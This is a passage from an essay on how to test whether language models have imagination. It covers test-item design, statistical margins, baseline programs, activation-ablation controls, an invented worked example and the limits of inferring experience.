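Published items let the tester compare a model's results with those of people in earlier studies, but the answers may be in the model's training data. New items avoid this problem. McCarty and Morales used both kinds, and no model solved all 12 of the published puzzles, which suggests that the models weren't just reproducing published solutions.

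A program can generate thousands of new items from a template and vary the number of objects or steps. However, a model may find a shortcut that works on every item from that template. Items written by hand are more varied but take much longer to produce. A sensible compromise is to generate most of the items, write some by hand, and check that the model does about equally well on both.

People should try the items before a model does. The hardest of McCarty and Morales's puzzles drew only one or two meaningful answers from everyone who tried them, so a model's failure on such an item means very little. Each item also needs an easy companion question, such as which objects the scene contains, to check that the model has followed the description. The tester should keep some items in reserve, because anything sent to a company's model is no longer fully private.

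### Fixing the score in advance

Multiple-choice questions are quick to mark and have a known chance level, but the options can hint at the answer. Free answers avoid this and show more of what the model has worked out, but someone has to grade them, ideally without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. Multiple choice is usually better for experiments that alter the model's activations, because the tester has to run the same items many times.

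The number of questions determines how small a difference the test can detect. If a model gets 70 percent right, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points with 50 questions, 6 with 200 and 3 with 800. Asking each question several times makes the score steadier, but four answers to each of 200 questions give a less precise score than one answer to each of 800. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which four answers per question halve the score's variance, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

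The tester also has to write down which result would count against the claim. For example, the claim might fail if the model does no better than a program that searches for similar text. Kousar and Zia (2026) set a good example in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, a study of image-recognition networks. After a pilot run but before the main runs, they decided how small an effect would count as no effect. They chose another threshold later and told readers to treat it as descriptive only.

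### Comparison groups

The most useful human comparison is between people with ordinary imagery and people with aphantasia. If the two groups do equally well, a good score doesn't require conscious imagery. If people with aphantasia do much worse, the task is a better test of imagery, though a model might still solve it in a way that neither group uses.

People with aphantasia are hard to find, and McCarty and Morales had only one in their study. A tester screening people at random would need between 1,250 and 5,000 volunteers to find 50. Recruiting from online aphantasia communities would be much easier, but their members have probably thought about imagery more than most people, so the comparison group should have a similar interest in the subject.

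A test should also give people and models similar conditions. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people beat language models at handling clauses nested inside other clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. For the same reason, a test that lets a model write reasoning tokens should let one group of people take notes or draw.

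A program that only retrieves text shows how many items a solver could answer by finding something similar. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme version, now called Blockhead, that converses by looking up every remark in a database of all possible exchanges. A tester can build a modest version that searches a large public collection of text for the passage most like each item, then picks the option that best fits that passage. If this program gets 60 percent right when chance is 25 percent, a model's score of 70 percent is unimpressive. A low score is less conclusive, because the model's private training data may contain passages that the public collection lacks.

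A program that follows a crude rule is also worth running through the test. *Representation in large language models* (2025) cites the finding that BERT, an early language model, relied partly on shared words to judge whether one sentence followed from another. In a test about imagined scenes, the rule might be to always choose the object that the description mentions last.

The last comparison is with the same model without its reasoning tokens. GPT-5, for example, did much worse on the letter puzzles with minimal reasoning. Removing the reasoning tokens takes away the model's written notes and also some of its computing time, because the model runs its whole network again for every token it writes. To separate the two effects, the tester can have the model write an equal number of useless tokens before it answers, for example by counting upwards. If the score recovers, the lost computing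 time mattered more than the lost notes. If the score stays low, the result is unclear, since the model may not have learned to use the extra time.

### Failures caused by the test

A model that fails without reasoning tokens may still have the ability the tester is looking for. Psychologists and linguists follow Noam Chomsky in distinguishing performance from competence. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how well a system's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without being competent, and one who knows the material may still perform badly because of nerves.

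Millière and Rathkopf describe three ways in which a language model can fail despite being competent. One is that the task may require an extra skill unrelated to the ability being tested. According to *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), models were nearly always right about the direction of cause and effect when choosing between options A and B, but could be confidently wrong when answering yes or no. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives the example of counting the letters in "strawberry", which a model may receive as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", so that a miscount is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. A puzzle that asks a model to imagine the word "bed" in a mirror could fail for the same reason, so the tester should first ask the model to spell the word.

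The model may also have too little computation available, as when it has to answer a problem with many steps immediately. Or one process may interfere with another. In an experiment with small networks that learned a kind of clock arithmetic, answers a network had memorised earlier still interfered after it had learned a general method. Similarly, when a model imagines a world where rolling balls speed up, the familiar pattern of balls slowing down might interfere.

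These explanations could excuse any failure, which would make the claim impossible to refute. A tester should accept one only if removing the supposed obstacle improves the score. If someone blames the yes-or-no format, the tester can offer the same items with options A and B. If the model still fails when it is allowed to reason and answers the companion questions correctly, the failure is evidence against the claim.

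Competence should also extend beyond a few easy cases. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends testing a family of problems that differ in complexity, and reports that strong models did reasonably well within a limited range but failed on the family as a whole. For imagination, the family might be scenes with two, four, eight or sixteen objects. People also lose track of large scenes, so the tester should report where scores begin to fall for models and for people, rather than require success at every size.

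Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a model's competence because it solves a problem differently from people. A network that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no person uses that method, while a huge table of memorised sums cannot. The warning applies well to constructive imagining, where the method only has to work for new scenes, but less well to imagistic imagining, because a claim about imagery is partly a claim about how the system solves the problem. A tester can fairly look for perceptual representations, as long as the report doesn't say that models that succeed without them failed at everything called imagination.

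### Intervening on activations

If a model's answers depend on an imagined object, changing the activations that represent the object should change the answers. The simplest change is to disable those activations, for example by replacing them with their average over many unrelated items. Swapping them for the activations that represent a different object or position is more informative, because a successful swap makes the model give the answer that would be right for the altered scene, whereas disabling can only make the model worse. Swapping is harder, however, because the tester has to know exactly what to insert.

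Any large disturbance can damage a network's answers, so the tester needs to compare the intended change with a control that disables random activations in the same place and by the same amount. Kousar and Zia disabled parts of several image-recognition networks and compared the damage with that from scrambled versions of the same change. In one network, MambaVision, the real and scrambled changes were almost equally harmful on average. In another, DeiT-Small, the real change was up to 4.2 percentage points worse. Without the scrambled version, the researchers might have mistaken the damage in MambaVision for evidence that the disabled parts had a specific function.

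*Causal Tongue-Tie* shows why swaps need this control too. The researchers took 42 questions that a model had answered wrongly and replaced its activations with those from questions it had answered correctly. This corrected 57.1 percent of the answers, but activations from randomly chosen questions corrected 31.0 percent. Only the 26.1-point difference is evidence that the specific content mattered.

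*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) adds a further check by also disabling a pattern that had failed its earlier tests. If removing that pattern changes the model's behaviour too, the procedure is probably disrupting the model generally.

A small effect can also mislead, because other parts of the network may do the same job as the disabled part. When Kousar and Zia removed all the parts of one type together, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the damage from removing them one at a time. If disabling one set of activations changes little, the tester should look for others that carry the same information before concluding that the model doesn't use it.

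### Rewording the items and changing the model

The tester should then repeat the test with different wording, names and order of options. A model that builds a scene should still do well after most of these changes, though some make the task harder. In a dispute Millière and Rathkopf discuss, models did worse on letter analogies when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics took this to mean that the models could not reason by analogy in general, while others replied that the shuffled version required counting, which those models did badly. Trying each change on people can help show whether it makes the task harder, but a change that is easy for people may still be hard for a model.

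Repeating the test on other models shows whether the result is specific to one model. This matters most for interventions, because testers can usually intervene only in open-weight models, and the rhyme experiments showed that success in one model is weak evidence about another.

### An invented example

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model builds a scene and uses it. In a typical item, a key lies on a table with its teeth pointing at the window. The door is opposite the window, and someone facing the window has the bed on the left and the wardrobe on the right. The model has to imagine turning the table a quarter-turn clockwise, then say whether the teeth now point at the window, the door, the bed or the wardrobe. The right answer is the wardrobe.

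The test has 200 such items, each about a different scene, and a model that guesses should get 25 percent right. The tester has used separate practice items to find activations that represent the imagined object and its direction. The tester announces that the claim will fail unless disabling these activations lowers the score by at least 15 percentage points more than disabling randomly chosen ones does.

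Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval for small tests, because the usual formula tends to make the uncertainty look too small. If a model gets all of 20 questions right, for instance, the usual formula gives an interval with no width at all, while the Wilson interval runs from 84 to 100 percent. For a proportion *p* of correct answers to *n* questions, it is:

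[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With *z* = 1.96, this gives a 95 percent interval. In the long run, about 95 percent of intervals calculated this way contain the true score.

| Condition (invented results) | Correct | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model unchanged | 140 of 200 | 70% | 63.3% to 75.9% |
| Imagined object disabled | 60 of 200 | 30% | 24.1% to 36.7% |
| Random activations disabled | 136 of 200 | 68% | 61.2% to 74.1% |

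The unchanged model scores clearly above chance. With the imagined object disabled, its score is too close to chance for the test to distinguish it from guessing.

The important comparison is between the two kinds of disabling. Since both used the same items, Miller recommends comparing them item by item. Suppose the model got 84 items right only with random activations disabled, and 8 right only with the object disabled. The difference is (84 − 8)/200, or 38 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary between sets of items, is:

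√[((84 + 8)/200 − 0.38²)/200] ≈ 0.040

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 8 points, so the interval runs from roughly 30 to 46 points. Even the lower end is well above the 15 points the tester required.

This interval assumes that the items are independent. If the tester had asked five questions about each of 40 scenes, a model that misread one scene might get all five wrong. In the worst case, the 200 answers would give only as much information as 40 independent ones, and the interval around 30 percent would run from 18 to 45 percent. In one reading test that Miller examined, allowing for related questions tripled the standard error.

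The result supports the claim that the model's answers depend on its representation of the imagined object. But disabling that representation might have removed the key entirely, so the tester should also check the companion question. If the model still answers that a key is on the table but can no longer answer where the teeth point, it has lost the layout rather than the key itself. A swap would be better still, because random damage is very unlikely to explain why the model answers "the bed" after the tester changes the starting direction from the window to the door.

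With those checks, this would be good evidence of constructive imagining. It would not show that the representation is perceptual, since the activations could encode something like the sentence "the teeth point at the window". It also would not be evidence of attitude imagining, because no item tests whether the model distinguishes the imagined room from a real one.

### What different results would mean

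The table covers the most likely patterns. "High" means well above both chance and the retrieval program.

| Results | Verdict |
|---|---|
| High on published items, near chance on new ones | The model probably recalls the answers |
| The retrieval program does about as well as the model | The items are unsuitable, so there is no verdict |
| Near chance, with wrong answers to the companion questions | The model didn't follow the items, so there is no verdict |
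| Near chance in several wordings, with reasoning allowed and the companion questions right | Evidence against the claim for this model and these settings |
| High with reasoning tokens, near chance without them | The model can construct the scene in writing, but may not be able to do so in its activations alone |
| High, but disabling either the object or random activations ruins the score | The intervention is too disruptive, and only the answers count as evidence |
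| High, and disabling the object changes little | The model may have a backup or use another method, and only the answers count as evidence |
| High, and only disabling the object brings the score near chance | Good evidence of constructive imagining, if the model still remembers what the item was about |
| As in the previous row, and the activations match those that pictures of the object produce | Evidence of mental imagery in Nanay's sense as well |
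| The model follows a pretend premise and keeps its factual answers and actions correct while the game is still in its context | Evidence of attitude imagining on Langland-Hassan's account, though Chasid would want more |

A model can fit more than one row. If it follows a pretend game perfectly but fails every item about turning tables, the tester should report both verdicts.

### Whether to add up the evidence

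Researchers who study consciousness in AI also have to work with rival theories. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 "indicator properties" drawn from several scientific theories. Four come from global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems through a shared space of limited capacity. These four include the limited workspace itself and the broadcasting of its contents to every system.

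Butlin and colleagues then examined how AI systems work to see which of these properties they have. They avoided behavioural tests because developers can train a system to imitate human behaviour even if it works very differently inside. They also assumed, as a working hypothesis, that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Their confidence that a system is conscious depends on how closely the system matches a theory, how well supported the theory is, and how likely the working hypothesis is. They concluded that no system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious barrier to building one.

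A tester could turn the theories of imagination into a similar list, with indicators such as keeping fiction apart from fact, improving with practice and having perceptual representations not caused by matching input. But it is much less clear whether adding up these indicators would make sense, because theories of imagination often disagree about what they are explaining, while the theories that Butlin and colleagues used are mostly rival explanations of the same thing, conscious experience. Nanay would even drop the concept of imagination.

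Suppose a tester is 90 percent confident that one model has attitude imagining and 10 percent confident that it has imagery. For another model, both figures are 50 percent. Both models average 50 percent, although they are very different. Reporting only the average would hide the most useful result of the test.

Combining evidence works better when two theories are about the same sense of imagination. Langland-Hassan and Chasid, for example, disagree about what attitude imagining requires. If a tester gives their theories weights of 60 and 40 percent, and thinks a model has a 90 percent chance of meeting Langland-Hassan's condition and a 20 percent chance of meeting Chasid's, the overall probability is:

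0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

This assumes that exactly one of the two theories is right. Even within one theory, counting indicators can mislead, because some matter only together. For example, a model that follows a pretend game but then books deliveries as though the dragon eggs were real has made a mistake about the crates, and is not halfway to attitude imagining.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a combined figure can depend on the weights. It sorts theories of consciousness by the level at which each describes a system, from outward behaviour to the relation between an organism and its environment, and combines the evidence in a statistical model. Depending on the assumptions, the probability that current language models can be conscious ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8. Chandaria and colleagues stress that this range shows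 how sensitive the result is to the assumptions and does not estimate the true probability.

Weights for theories of imagination would be at least as hard to justify. The call for papers for *Philosophical Psychology*'s *Special Issue on Imagination, Creativity and Artificial Intelligence* noted that nobody had yet developed an account of the role of imagination in computational creativity. For now, reporting a separate result for each sense is better, and readers who want a single figure can choose their own weights.

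### What no test could show about experience

Passing every test in the table, including those for imagery, would not show whether picturing the key feels like anything to the model. The model's self-reports can't settle this, because it may only be imitating human descriptions. Its activations can show what information it represents and how it uses that information, but inferring experience from them requires a theory of which processes are conscious.

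Researchers have developed such theories mainly by studying people. They compare brain activity when someone reports seeing a shape with activity when the person doesn't notice the same shape, and they assume the reports are a good guide to experience. The theories may not apply to a system as different from people as a language model. Butlin and colleagues also acknowledge that even if a process is enough for consciousness in humans, we don't know how far it can change before it stops being enough.

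Chandaria and colleagues avoid the question of what consciousness ultimately is by asking only which kinds of organisation go with which experiences. They must assume that researchers can discover such a connection. Someone who rejects that assumption could accept every measurement of a model and still not know whether it has experiences. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that experts do not know whether advanced AI systems are conscious and will not find out in time to guide society.

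Nanay thinks some people with aphantasia have unconscious imagery. We would call any such imagery unconscious because these people tell us they experience no picture. We have much less reason to believe the same report from a model with a similar representation, and just as little reason to believe a detailed description of the picture from that model.
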